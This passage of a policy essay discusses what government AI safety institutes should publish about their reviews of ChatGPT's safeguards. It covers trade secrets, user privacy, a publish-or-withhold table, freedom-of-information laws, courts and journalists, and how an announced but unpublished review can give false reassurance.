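Security is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a set of questions about making weapons. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in later models' training data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore recommends keeping some questions private. But an attacker gains little from knowing which companies take part in a programme or how long the government has to test a model.

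Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the two institutes share some kinds of information with their counterparts abroad, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Officials could use the same approach to decide what to tell the public about a review.

**Trade secrets** include customer lists and a classifier's design, but not the fact that the classifier misses one threat in ten. Reviewers also have secrets to protect, and *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluations of AI, argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. Reviewers can keep their questions from the company during the test, so that it can't prepare, and still publish the results afterwards.

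Users' privacy rules out publishing conversations or case files, but usually not totals, unless they are small enough to identify someone. For example, if OpenAI reported one police referral from a small town in March, neighbours might guess who was referred. Reporting totals by country and quarter would mostly avoid this.

Staff may admit more to a reviewer if they know that nobody will quote them. That justifies keeping interview notes and early drafts private, but not withholding the conclusions. NASA's anonymised aviation reports protect candour and still inform the public.

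For most safeguards, a reviewer could publish useful facts without the sensitive details:

| Subject | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Number found, hours needed, how many the company has fixed | The wording and technique |
| Police referrals | Totals by country and quarter, and the number of accounts staff reviewed | Individual cases |
| Referral threshold | The general criteria and who makes the final decision | Exact scores and warning signs |
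| Classifiers | Share of threats missed and of harmless messages flagged | Cut-off scores and examples that get through |
| Age prediction | Share of teenagers treated as adults, and of adults treated as teenagers | The signals the system uses |
| Staff review | Typical and slowest response times | Names and shift patterns |

Geist would go further on referrals by requiring companies to disclose their full standards for escalating a case and their yearly totals of disclosures to governments and police. Publishing the totals is a good idea. Publishing the general criteria would be safer than publishing the full standards, and would be enough for the public to debate whether the threshold is too high.

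Even figures that are safe to publish can mislead if the company chooses which ones to release. Suppose staff read 95 of 100 urgent flags within 10 minutes but take three days to read each of the other five. The median response time is at most 10 minutes and the mean is almost four hours, but readers can't tell from either figure that five people waited three days. The report should also give the slowest times.

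Publishing error rates also carries some risk, because a malicious user could use them to find the weakest chatbot. The reviewer could give the company a set period to fix a serious weakness, then publish the rate whether or not the company has fixed it. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it.

### How else can the public find out?

Parliaments can question a minister in public and ask for a publication date. Canadian senators learned in April that the institute would report to Solomon, so they could follow up. But legislators can't question a minister effectively about a document they haven't seen, and TechRadar reported that the US Congress also lacked details of the framework.

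**Public auditors** can examine the institute instead of the company. Canada's auditor general, for example, could check what access the institute asked for and whether it followed up on its findings. Such audits usually take a long time and focus on how a programme is run, so they are unlikely to show whether ChatGPT responds safely to a suicidal user.

**Freedom-of-information laws** apply to the government's records, not OpenAI's, and have broad exceptions. Canada's law allows the government to withhold advice to ministers and protects companies' confidential information, so a request might not reveal the institute's advice about OpenAI. Even a refusal can be informative. The American list of withheld records included the framework's title, date and length, and showed that officials had been clearing trusted partners since June.

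Courts can order the US government to release records it has wrongly withheld, and the government must justify withholding them. But the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, confirmed that agencies may withhold properly classified information. Judges can ask whether an official had the authority to classify a document and whether the official can describe the harm from releasing it. They are less likely to overrule the official's judgement about national security.

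**Journalists** can work faster than any of these and don't need the government's permission. They revealed some of the main terms of the American framework within days, and they also revealed what was in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. But they depend on what sources are willing to leak, and readers often can't check an anonymous account.

### Can an unpublished review give false reassurance?

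An unpublished review can make people trust a chatbot more than the evidence justifies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all reviews find good safeguards and half find serious problems. A minister announces that a review has "strengthened protections" after 90 percent of the good results and 60 percent of the bad ones. Someone who hears the announcement should raise their estimate that the safeguards are good only from 50 to 60 percent. If they assume that ministers make such announcements only after good results, they will be far too confident.

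This reassurance could outweigh the benefit of the review. If a review leads to repairs that cut harmful answers by 10 percent per conversation, but reassured parents let their children have 20 percent more conversations, the number of harmful answers rises by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Legislators and journalists may also lose interest if they think the government has dealt with the problem.

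Critics of the American framework disagree about how secrecy would affect trust. Smaller AI developers worried that it would favour models that looked "government-approved", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini thought the secrecy might reduce confidence in the government's ability to vet models. Both could be right about different people, but these are predictions of how people would react to the framework, and neither measures how people use chatbots.

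To measure the effect, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same chatbot with no notice, a notice that a government institute had reviewed it, or that notice and a summary of the findings. They could then compare how often each group checked a doubtful medical answer before relying on it. If people who saw only the notice checked less often, that would show the notice had falsely reassured them.

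Governments can word their announcements more carefully without waiting for such a study. In April, for example, Solomon could have said which of OpenAI's documents the institute had read, whether it had tested ChatGPT, and that it had not yet concluded whether the safeguards worked.
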